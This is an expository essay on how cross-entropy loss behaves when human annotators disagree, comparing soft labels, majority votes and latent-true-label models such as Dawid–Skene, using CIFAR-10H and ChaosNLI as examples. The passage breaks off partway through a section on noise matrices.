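# What cross-entropy loss learns when human labels disagree

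## What the loss rewards when annotators disagree

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images into "cat" or "dog", or comments into "rude" or "not rude". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on examples labeled by people, called annotators. Annotators often give different labels to the same example. The classifier's builder must then decide what the network should learn from the disagreement, and the choice of loss, the number that training reduces, determines much of this. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers and for language models, which are in effect very large classifiers whose classes are the possible next pieces of a text.

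When each label comes from an individual annotator, cross-entropy is lowest if the predicted probability of each label equals the proportion of annotators who would give it. If 70% of annotators would call a comment rude, a model minimizes the loss by giving "rude" a probability of 0.7, whether or not the question has a right answer. Researchers accept this result but disagree about whether a model should learn those proportions.

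### Votes, labels and the pool

A network of this kind computes one raw score (a logit) per class. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. We call this predicted distribution q and write qₖ for the probability of class k. Choosing an answer from q, such as the most probable class, is a separate step that comes after the loss is computed.

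Suppose ten people read a comment and seven of them call it rude. A hard label assigns 1 to one class and 0 to every other, so each person's vote is a hard label. A soft label gives each class a probability, here the vote shares, 0.7 for "rude" and 0.3 for "not rude". A majority label is the hard label a developer gets by keeping only the most frequent answer, here "rude".

The ten people represent the annotator pool, which is everyone who might have labelled the comment, given the developer's recruitment methods and instructions. For each item the pool has an annotator distribution p, where pₖ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator answers k. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, formally assume that annotators draw their labels for a given item independently from the same distribution. The vote shares are then the maximum-likelihood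 estimate of that distribution, and the majority label is the one with the highest estimated probability. Ten votes give only a rough estimate. If the pool splits exactly 70/30, ten randomly drawn annotators give exactly seven "rude" votes only about 27% of the time. In the calculations that follow, 0.7 is the pool's actual probability of answering "rude", not an estimate from ten votes.

### Where the minimum lies

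For one item with observed label y, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gave to y. The loss is 0.357 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability is 0.7, and 4.605 nats if it is 0.01. The loss depends only on the probability of the observed label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The label comes from a random annotator, so what matters over many labels is the average, with each class weighted by how often annotators choose it:

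expected loss = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Now add and subtract the same quantity, Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, and regroup:

expected loss = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ + Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the annotator distribution, which measures how spread out the answers are. It does not depend on the model's predictions, q, so the model can change the loss only through the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q.

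That second term, KL(p‖q), is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = qₖ / pₖ, multiplying by pₖ and summing over the classes that annotators use turns the left side into −KL(p‖q) and the right side into a sum that is at most Σ qₖ − Σ pₖ = 1 − 1 = 0. So KL(p‖q) ≥ 0, and it is zero only if qₖ = pₖ for every class. The expected loss therefore reaches its minimum only at q = p.

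For the rude comment, the expected loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), where q now stands for the predicted probability of "rude". The minimum is 0.611, at q = 0.7. This is the entropy of the labels, so even a model that interprets the comment perfectly can't get below it. An even guess of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.693. Overconfidence can raise it far more, to 0.765 at q = 0.9 and to 1.389 at q = 0.99, which is more than twice the minimum, because three annotators in ten give an answer to which the model assigned a probability of 1%.

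Statisticians worked this out for probability forecasts, such as weather forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They trace the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign flipped, at least to I. J. Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation of proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956. In annotation, the event being forecast is the next annotator's answer.

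The Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the hard label, is also strictly proper and has its minimum at the same place as cross-entropy. Accuracy corresponds to the zero-one score, which gives a reward when the class predicted as most probable is the observed one. Gneiting and Raftery list this score as proper but not strictly proper. On the rude comment, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both earn an expected reward of 0.7 under this score.

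### One label per item gives the same target

A model can learn a 70/30 split without having many annotators label every comment. The derivation used only the average of −ln q_y over random annotators, and the loss on one random annotator's label has that average as its expected value.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) states this as a proposition and extends it to the gradient, the set of slopes that training follows downhill. For softmax outputs, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw scores is q − e_y, where e_y is the hard label written as a row of zeros with a single 1. Averaged over random annotators, the slope is q − p, exactly what the full soft label would give. Suppose a model currently predicts 0.5 for "rude". A "rude" vote gives a slope of −0.5 on the "rude" score, and a "not rude" vote gives +0.5. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average to −0.2,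 so on balance training raises the score. At a prediction of 0.7, the slopes are −0.3 and +0.7 and their weighted average is zero, so on average training leaves the score unchanged.

Using a single label adds noise to the gradient but no bias. By the same proposition, it raises the gradient's expected squared length by 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is zero when annotators are unanimous, 0.42 for a 70/30 split and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. The noise is therefore largest on the items annotators disagree about most.

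Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) make the same argument independently in an appendix to *Distributed NLI*. They average the divergence between each annotator's hard label and the prediction, and find that this average is smallest exactly when the prediction equals the annotators' average label. (The printed derivation has a ratio of two logarithms where it needs the logarithm of a ratio, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) They add that in the two large collections of sentence pairs they train on, the labels only roughly count as those of individual annotators, because the collections' creators used a vote among five annotators to filter out noisy labels.

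A developer with money for ten thousand labels can buy one label for each of ten thousand comments or ten labels for each of a thousand. Either way, the same predicted distribution minimizes the expected loss. Disagreement among annotators therefore still affects training when each item has only one label, even though no item has conflicting labels.

### Collapsing the votes first

If the developer takes a majority vote before training, the rude comment gets the single label "rude", and the loss on it is just −ln q. This loss falls as q rises towards 1, and a softmax never outputs exactly 1, so the loss on this comment always favors a higher q, however long training continues. A comment that 51% of the pool finds rude now has the same target as one that everybody finds rude. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that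 training an image classifier on the most common label would be optimal only if every other category had probability zero.

With a small panel, the majority label is random. If 70% of the annotator pool would call a comment "rude" and 30% would not, five random annotators return a "rude" majority about 84% of the time. Over many such comments, each with its own panel of five, predicting about 0.84 would minimize cross-entropy. Majority voting therefore exaggerates the 70/30 split, and the best prediction approaches 1 only as the panel grows.

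A developer can also keep the votes as they are and change the loss. Mean absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the hard label, which comes to 2 − 2q_y. For the rude comment, its expected value is 1.4 − 0.8q, which falls steadily until q = 1. The best prediction under this loss therefore puts all the probability on the most frequent class, even if that class leads by a single percentage point. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities and reject it as improper because it encourages overprediction at the peaks of the forecaster's distribution.

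| Predicted probability of "rude" | Cross-entropy, labels from random annotators | Cross-entropy, majority label | Mean absolute error, labels from random annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | **0.611** | 0.357 | 0.840 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.105 | 0.680 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | **0.010** | **0.608** |

People who regard minority votes as mistakes may want a loss whose minimum is unaffected by them, though a forecaster would count this as a defect. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a loss noise-tolerant if wrong labels leave its minimiser unchanged, and shows that mean absolute error meets sufficient conditions for this. It does so because it is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. If there are two labels and an annotator gives the wrong one with probability 0.3,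 the expected loss is 0.7 times the loss on the right label plus 0.3 times the loss on the wrong one. Since the two losses always sum to 2, this equals 0.4 times the loss on the right label plus a constant, so the same prediction minimises it with or without the noise. Cross-entropy is neither symmetric nor bounded above, and *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) cites both features to explain its sensitivity to label noise.

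Olmin and Lindsten (2021) prove in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that a loss that is robust in this sense is never strictly proper. If dissenting labels don't change where the loss reaches its minimum, that minimum can't reflect how many of them there were.

### A question with a right answer

In a second example, ten people work out 17 × 24. Seven answer 408, which is correct, and three make a slip and answer 398. As before, we assume that the whole pool would give these answers in the same proportions.

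The same derivation applies here. The expected loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), where q is now the predicted probability of 408, and it is lowest at q = 0.7. On labels from this pool, a model that assigned 0.99 to the correct product would have an expected loss of 1.389, against 0.611 for a model that reproduced the annotators' error rate. If seven in ten annotators answered 398 instead, the best prediction would be 0.7 for 398.

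The same result holds for a language model that writes out its answer. Its loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on each token. Because the token probabilities multiply, this sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. The classes are all the strings a person might write, and the expected loss is still lowest when the model's distribution matches the distribution of what people write.

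The derivation uses only p, which describes the annotators, and q, the model's output. The loss is therefore minimized at the same q whether or not 408 is the product of 17 and 24, and whether or not the comment has a correct verdict. Olmin and Lindsten reach the same result by assuming that a clean label exists and that annotators sometimes corrupt it. They note that a strictly proper loss then leads a flexible model toward the distribution of the corrupted labels. For two classes, when the clean label is certain and the error rate is 0.3, their formula gives 0.7 and 0.3, the same probabilities as when annotators split 70 to 30 on a comment because they simply disagree.

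### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that labels are random draws from the pool. It fails if annotators see one another's answers, or if a developer sends the difficult items to a special team. The assumption also doesn't specify the pool, and different recruits or instructions would give a different p. One annotator can label hundreds of comments without changing the loss minimum for any of them, but a data set that gets most of its labels from a few annotators will estimate the pool's proportions less accurately than its number of labels suggests.

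The model must also be flexible enough to give each item its own prediction, because the best q was derived for one item at a time. A model too simple to distinguish a comment that 90% of annotators find rude from one that 50% find rude has to give both the same prediction. If the two kinds of comment are equally common, its best choice is 0.7.

There must also be enough data, because without it a flexible network can overfit. The expected loss is an average over all the labels that might have been drawn, but a training set contains only the labels that were. If each comment has one label and the network is large enough to memorise them, it can bring the training loss close to zero by predicting each comment's label with near-certainty. Olmin and Lindsten describe training as a phase in which the model approaches the minimiser of the expected loss, followed by a phase of overfitting in which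 it moves away again. On this account, early stopping is an attempt to stop near the closest point. With enough distinct but similar comments, the network learns the proportions of the labels instead of memorising them. The theorem identifies the minimum of the expected loss, but trained networks often end up somewhere else, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the predicted distributions may not be reliable.

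### Two data sets with many votes per item

Testing these claims against real annotators requires items with far more labels than the usual few. Two public datasets provide such items, and much of the experimental work on disagreement uses one or the other.

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer, ship and truck. They used the entire test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 per category, rather than selecting contentious ones. They recruited 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to categorise 200 images as quickly and accurately as possible. After dropping 14 workers who did badly on obvious images, they had 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image and at least 47 for each. They chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because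 people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Each photograph still shows a particular thing, so when workers disagree about an image there is usually a correct answer, as in the multiplication example.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal built ChaosNLI (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020) by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three older data sets. In two of them, SNLI and MNLI, an annotator reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the context, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie and colleagues kept only the SNLI and MNLI items on which the original majority had been three votes out of five, which left 1,514 and 1,599 items. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, where the annotator picks the likelier of two explanations for a pair of events.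 Only the SNLI and MNLI items were selected for borderline agreement, although Baan and colleagues describe all three parts that way.

Annotators disagreed much more on the selected SNLI items, where the average entropy of the 100 votes is 0.80, than in a pilot with 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed, where it was 0.31. One selected item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the new annotators split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither" on the statement that the person is falling to safety with it. The most frequent label changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, which suggests that three-to-two majorities are often unreliable. However, these changes affect only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets from which the items came.

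Nie and colleagues also screened the ChaosNLI annotators strictly. For the SNLI and MNLI parts, 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and the researchers later blocked others whose answers differed too often from near-unanimous labels. The remaining annotators agree on easy cases, so their disagreement on the selected items is harder to attribute to carelessness. The large number of votes also makes the estimated proportions fairly precise. For a true share of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 votes, 0.06 with the 51 in CIFAR-10H, and 0.14 with ten.

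## The view that the annotator distribution is the right target

Some researchers want a model to predict how the annotator pool's answers divide, because they regard that distribution as the ground truth for judging predictions. They give two reasons, often together. The first is that categories like "rude" are vague, so a divided vote on a comment records something true about it. The second is that a blurry photograph leaves its subject uncertain, and the spread of people's answers estimates the odds better than a single label does. In the second case, the annotator distribution is an estimate of something outside the annotators, so it can be wrong.

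### Categories with blurred edges

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, base their argument on vagueness, using mainly medical examples. They asked annotators which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence reports that patients with severe renal failure who took gadolinium agents show signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". By the official definitions, "cause" requires strict sufficient causality, while "side effect" requires only the possibility that a drug brings the condition on. But most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that it has no one true interpretation.

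Project managers usually respond to low agreement by writing longer instructions. Aroyo and Welty think this mostly hides the problem. The guidelines of one earlier project told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as locating her in the capital. Such a rule raises agreement without making the labels better. In the medical task, even experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer covered 95% of what they agreed on. Experts were also more likely than lay workers to mark a relation that the sentence didn't state, because they knew from their training that it was true.

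Aroyo and Welty keep the answers of 15 or so workers per sentence and use the spread to measure how clearly the sentence expresses each relation. They call this crowd truth. They also make the very strong general claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and depends mostly on agreement.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) presents a more limited version of this view. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. In one of her examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which an annotator could reasonably label as a yes or a no. She distinguishes this kind of variation, which arises even when people give their best judgment, from errors such as slips of attention. She also accepts that a single ground truth makes sense where people largely agree,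 as they do about the capital of Italy.

Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, define ground truth as the distribution of all the labels that a population of annotators could produce if asked. They concede that this definition ignores "the near-certainty that some annotators are unreliable", but defend it as a transparent way to keep information that developers normally throw away before training. They add that in tasks such as hate-speech detection, the minority votes may be the views of vulnerable groups.

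If the truth about an item is defined by what everybody would say, most of it is unobserved. Weerasooriya and colleagues use data sets that average between 2.5 and ten labels per item. Their model, DisCo, therefore learns about annotators as well as items. For a new item, it predicts a distribution for every annotator in the training set and averages these distributions. Measured by KL divergence, DisCo did better on three of seven label sets than a method that pools the labels of similar items, and worse on the other four.

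Some researchers still defend this view. In a review of annotation research published between 2020 and 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy" of treating disagreement as technical noise.

### Votes as an estimate of the odds

Peterson and colleagues, who collected the CIFAR-10H votes, want a classifier that does well on images it has never seen. Its expected loss on those images weights each class by p(y|x), the probability that an image x belongs to class y. For example, if 70% of the scenes that could have produced nearly the same 32-by-32 pixels contain a cat and 30% a dog, then 0.7 is the best prediction for "cat", and a hard label of 1 is biased.

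Nobody can sample those scenes, so Peterson and colleagues use human labels instead. They argue that if we expect the human distribution to reflect the natural one better than a single label does, we can use the human distribution as an improved estimator of p(y|x). This argument doesn't require "cat" to be vague. The photographed animal either was a cat or wasn't, and the uncertainty comes from the poor image.

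This argument has a gap, though, because vote shares and odds are different quantities. The workers were told to be as accurate as possible. Suppose they all correctly judged the odds for the blurry image to be 70 to 30 and gave the more likely answer. The vote would then be 100 to 0. Vote shares match the odds only if people's impressions differ by just the right amount, and no theorem guarantees that they do. Vote shares might still be a better estimate of the odds than a hard label, but that needs evidence.

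Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network, once on the vote shares and once on ordinary hard labels, and tested both versions against fixed labels from other image collections. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the voted set, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder collection whose images come from neighbouring categories, such as zebras labelled as horses. Cross-entropy against the fixed labels fell by 29% on the first collection and 38% on the second. Accuracy and loss improved for every network on every test collection.

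Results were less uniform in another of their experiments. The researchers took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training them on the voted images with various targets. For one network, PyramidNet, the loss against CIFAR-10's standard labels on held-out images was 0.13 after training on vote shares and 0.11 after training on hard labels. On 2,000 newly collected images, the loss was lower with vote shares (0.35) than with hard labels (0.38). Most of the other networks showed the same reversal. The votes evidently carry information that helps a network perform better on unfamiliar images, as Peterson and colleagues predicted. This doesn't show that 0.7 is the correct probability for any particular image.

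### The experiments of Singh and colleagues

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit recent statement of the view in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct learning target and "not a noisy estimate of it". In the same introduction, they also call the vote shares a far better estimate of p(y|x) than any single annotator's vote. These two statements are consistent only if p(y|x) means the annotator distribution itself. The second is then true but unsurprising, since a hundred votes estimate a proportion better than one vote does. If p(y|x) means odds in the world, as it does for Peterson and colleagues, the vote shares are an estimate of it, and possibly a bad one.

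Singh and colleagues compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using three data sets:

- the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI;
- POPQUORN, 3,700 texts that people rated for politeness on five levels, with an average of 6.7 votes each;
- 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, which the researchers sampled evenly across levels of disagreement so that contentious images would be well represented.

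They froze the large pretrained networks that turn each text or image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and trained only a small two-layer classifier on top. Because the embeddings were identical, any difference in the results comes from the labels and the classifier's training. They searched for good training settings separately for each kind of label, then retrained the best configurations with ten random seeds.

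| Data set | KL to vote shares: majority-label training | KL to vote shares: vote-share training | Fall in KL | Accuracy: majority-label training | Accuracy: vote-share training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (contentious sample) | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

All three falls in KL are statistically significant, but the only significant difference in accuracy is the 3.5-point gain on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the models were more uncertain on the items that divided people, by correlating the entropy of the predictions with the entropy of the votes. Training on vote shares raised this correlation from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI and from 0.353 to 0.493 on the images. On POPQUORN they report an increase of 24%. Despite the improvement on ChaosNLI,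 the model's entropy is still a poor predictor of which sentence pairs people will disagree about.

The abstract and conclusion of the latest version, dated 31 July 2026, both give an average KL reduction of 32%. That figure is wrong, or at least the table above doesn't support it. The percentages in the table follow from the reported KL values, and their mean is about 20%. The 32% matches the reduction on the image data alone.

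Singh and colleagues also make a mistake in arguing for this direction of KL. They say that the reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), would be lowest at (1, 0, 0) when the votes split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so would favour majority labels. But KL(q‖p) is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, at that point and zero when q equals the vote shares, p. If the model can output any distribution, both directions have their minimum at p. Their minima can differ only if the model can't output p. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but correcting it removes the argument that only one direction is consistent with their position.

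### A perfect predictor with a bad calibration score

Baan and colleagues defend the same target by criticizing expected calibration error, the usual measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. This measure sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the model's top answer. Within each bin, it compares the average of those probabilities with the fraction of top answers that were correct. It then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. When a model is 90% confident, it should be correct nine times in ten. On most data sets, "correct" means the answer matches the majority label.

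An oracle that predicts the exact vote shares for every item always gives the majority label as its top answer, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin. Its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. If every comment split 70/30, it would be 70% confident and 100% correct, for a calibration error of 0.3. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's error was 0.25, which implies that the winning answer had about three quarters of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, had a better calibration error, 0.14, even though it matched the majority on only 74% of items.

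They then applied temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence that divides all of a model's logits by one number. RoBERTa's calibration error dropped to 0.03, but its predictions barely moved towards the votes. Their average total variation distance from the vote shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, fell from 0.26 to 0.22; the oracle's distance is zero. Scaling reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions. Baan and colleagues propose measuring calibration against the vote shares item by item. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) studies the question with six networks on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI.

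The oracle result is a good reason not to judge a predictor of votes by a score built on majority labels, but it is a weaker argument about what to predict. Calibration is agreement with the frequency of some event, and the two sides have different events in mind. When 70% of annotators answer "rude", a prediction of 0.7 is exactly right about how often a random annotator gives that answer, but badly underconfident about whether it is the majority answer. Someone who wants the product of 17 and 24 can reasonably object to an oracle that gives 408 a probability of 0.7, since its top answer would be right every time across many such problems. Baan and colleagues restrict their claim to tasks with inherent disagreement, so the oracle looks like the ideal only if the reader accepts that the task is of this kind.

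### Can a better fit to the votes support the view?

In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the test measure is the training loss minus a constant, the entropy of the votes. They present this as an advantage because training then optimizes what the evaluation measures. But this means the experiment can't establish whether the votes are the right target. It shows only that models trained to match vote shares match them better than models trained to match something else. The selection of training settings also favors this result, since each group used the settings with the lowest validation loss on its own kind of label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also use cross-entropy against held-out vote shares as their primary measure, but this is harmless in their study because they compare ways of delivering the same votes in training and ask how well a network learns the distribution, not whether the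 distribution is the right target.

Suppose somebody repeated the experiment with a few thousand multiplication problems, each worked out by a hundred people. Training on vote shares would very likely give a lower KL to the votes. On 17 × 24, a model that reproduced people's mistakes would score better than one that put 0.99 on 408. Entropy correlation would probably improve too, because people make more mistakes on harder problems. Accuracy need not fall, since 408 is the top answer either way. These results would look much like those of Singh and colleagues, but they would not show that 398 is three-tenths correct.

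Scoring everything on majority labels would be just as circular in the other direction. A better test would use labels that don't come from the votes, and the fixed labels of Peterson and colleagues come closest. People chose those labels too, but not the people whose votes trained the networks. Such a test assumes that each image has a correct class, so it can support the claim that votes are good evidence about the world but not the claim that no correct class exists.

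Those who defend the annotator distribution as the target for vague categories answer the charge of circularity by saying that their case rests on what kind of concept rudeness is, not on how well a model fits the votes. If the meaning of "rude" is just how competent speakers apply the word, there is no further fact for the votes to get right or wrong, so no outside check can exist. A lexicographer checking a definition against usage is in the same position. On this account, the experiments show only that a model can learn the distribution.

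This reply meets the circularity objection where the category really is of that kind. But a divided vote can't establish that by itself, because arithmetic mistakes divide votes too. Plank allows a single ground truth where annotators highly agree, but agreement is an unreliable guide. Only seven in ten people got 17 × 24 right, even though it has a single correct answer. Aroyo and Welty exempt mathematics by name, which handles the multiplication correctly, but their exemption doesn't cover a blurry photograph of a cat.

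Vagueness also doesn't by itself justify using vote shares as the target. If "cause" and "side effect" are both acceptable readings of the gadolinium sentence, one could say that both labels apply. On a form that permits only one answer, the shares then show which acceptable reading people happened to pick. Aroyo and Welty let their workers tick several relations, and they score each relation by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of all the squared vote counts. If one relation gets seven votes and another gets three, their scores are 0.92 and 0.39, and Aroyo and Welty treat each score as the probability that the sentence expresses that relation. Cross-entropy on the individual votes would instead teach a model 0.7 and 0.3. Somebody who accepts that rudeness is vague still needs a reason to prefer one pair of numbers to the other. The plainest reason to prefer 0.7 and 0.3 is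 to predict what a random annotator would say.

For 17 × 24, neither argument supports a target of 0.7. The product isn't vague, and the probability that it equals 408 isn't 70%, so the condition Peterson and colleagues attach to their estimator isn't met. The argument from vagueness fits the rude comment much better, but votes on that comment can also be mistaken. Aroyo and Welty discard workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker, so they keep a minority whose members agree with each other. Plank lists separating errors from signal as an open challenge. If one of the three people who answered "not rude" missed the sarcasm, that vote is an error by Plank's definition, and removing it raises the share of "rude" to seven in nine, or about 0.78. By the definition of Weerasooriya and colleagues, the vote counts like any other, and the share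 stays at 0.7.

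## The view that labels are error-prone reports of a fixed answer

The three people who answered 398 to 17 × 24 made a mistake. Many researchers treat disagreement in general this way. They assume that each item has one correct answer, a latent true label, which nobody observes directly and which annotators report with some error. Ten votes are then evidence about an answer that doesn't depend on them, like readings of one temperature from ten imperfect thermometers. On this view, the target should be the probability that each answer is correct given the votes, which can be far from the vote share.

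The view is most convincing where somebody can check the answer. A skin lesion is either malignant or benign, and a biopsy can settle which. Dermatologists who see only a photograph may disagree, because the photograph leaves out information and some read it better than others. The patient wants to know how likely the lesion is to be malignant, and the dermatologists' opinions matter only as evidence about that.

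### What seven votes to three are worth

Suppose that 408 and 398 are the only candidates for 17 × 24, and that they seem equally likely before anyone votes. Suppose also that each person is right with probability 0.7, whichever answer is correct, and that people err independently. If 408 is correct, the probability of the ten votes is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³. If 398 is correct, it is 0.3⁷ × 0.7³. By Bayes' rule, the odds on 408 are the ratio of the two:

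odds = (0.7⁷ × 0.3³) / (0.3⁷ × 0.7³) = (0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

This gives a probability of 0.967. The three votes for 398 cancel three of the votes for 408, so the probability depends only on the lead of four votes. Four unanimous votes for 408 would give the same result.

The same ten votes can therefore give 408 a target of 0.7 (the vote share), 1 (the majority label) or 0.967 (the probability that 408 is correct). The gap between the vote share and the probability widens with more votes. If a hundred people split 70 to 30, the vote share is still 0.7, but the odds on 408 rise to (0.7 / 0.3)⁴⁰, more than 500 trillion to one.

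These figures depend on the assumed accuracy. If each person were right only 51% of the time, a lead of four votes would give a probability of 0.54. The figures depend even more on the assumption that people answer independently. Suppose the seven people who answered 408 copied it from one source, so their answers count as one vote against three. The odds for 408 are then (0.7 / 0.3)⁻², or 0.184, and its probability falls to about 0.155. The tally is seven to three in both cases, so we can't tell from it which calculation applies.

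Wrong answers sometimes indicate whether the errors were independent. A slip in multiplication could produce many different numbers. If nine wrong answers were equally likely, three people who erred independently would all give the same one only once in 81 times. Three wrong answers of 398 therefore suggest a common cause, such as the same dropped carry.

### Estimating the annotators and the answers together

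The calculation took each person's accuracy as known. Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct answers, and a project that had those wouldn't need annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the accuracies and the correct answers together, with medical records in mind. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the original data, in which several anesthetists, working from a standard form, rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

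The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that answer when that class is true. Error rates can therefore differ by class, which a single accuracy figure would not show. For example, a cautious dermatologist might call 95% of malignant lesions malignant, but also 40% of benign ones. Her answer "malignant" raises the odds of malignancy by a factor of only 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, while her answer "benign" lowers them by a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12.

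The model also has a prevalence πₖ for each class k, the proportion of items that belong to it. Write θⱼ(y | k) for the probability that annotator j answers y when the true class is k. Given the true class, the model assumes that annotators answer independently. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each class once the votes yⱼ are in:

P(true class is k | votes) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | k) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | m)

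In the 17 × 24 example, the two answers each had a prevalence of one half, and every labeler had the same confusion matrix, with a 0.7 probability of giving the correct answer and 0.3 of giving the wrong one.

Neither the matrices nor the true classes are known at the start, so the method alternates between estimating each from the other, a procedure called expectation–maximization (EM). It can begin with the vote shares as provisional probabilities for each item's true class. Using these as weights, it counts how often each annotator gave each answer to items of each class, which yields the confusion matrices, and it averages the probabilities over the items to get the prevalences. It then updates the probabilities using the formula above and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Toloka, a data-labeling company, offers the method in its software for combining crowd answers.

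The method can rate annotators without an answer key. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer ten yes-or-no questions. Ann and Ben agree on all ten, and Cara agrees with them on five. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each person is as accurate when the correct answer is "yes" as when it is "no", and that the two answers are correct equally often.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
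|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Ann and Ben are right where Cara disagrees | 0.667 | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy of Ann and of Ben | 0.833 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy of Cara | 0.667 | 0.527 | 0.500 |

At first, Ann and Ben outvote Cara two to one on the disputed questions. This makes them look more accurate than Cara, so their votes count for more in the next round, which makes them look more accurate still. In the final estimates, Ann and Ben are always right and Cara is no better than chance.

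Ten questions are too few to show that an annotator never errs. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often yields probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they prefer a Bayesian version that starts from a mild assumption about each annotator. By default, that assumption carries the weight of roughly eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct.

A larger sample wouldn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the table would look the same if Ann and Ben had learned the same wrong rule. Cara might be the only one who was right on the disputed questions, and the method would still rate her as a guesser.

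Even if annotators make errors independently, their votes determine the answer only under certain conditions. With two annotators and two classes, there are four possible combinations of votes. Their frequencies add up to one, so they supply only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence of one class and two error rates per annotator. A third annotator brings both counts to seven. Even then, a second solution predicts exactly the same votes. It swaps the two true classes, so annotators who were usually right in the first solution are usually wrong in the second. Ruling it out requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

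### A noise matrix inside the network

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the votes, not the photograph or comment being labeled. A neural network can use both if its builder separates its prediction of the true label from its prediction of what annotators will answer. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) do this with a noise matrix, which is a confusion matrix for the whole labeling process.

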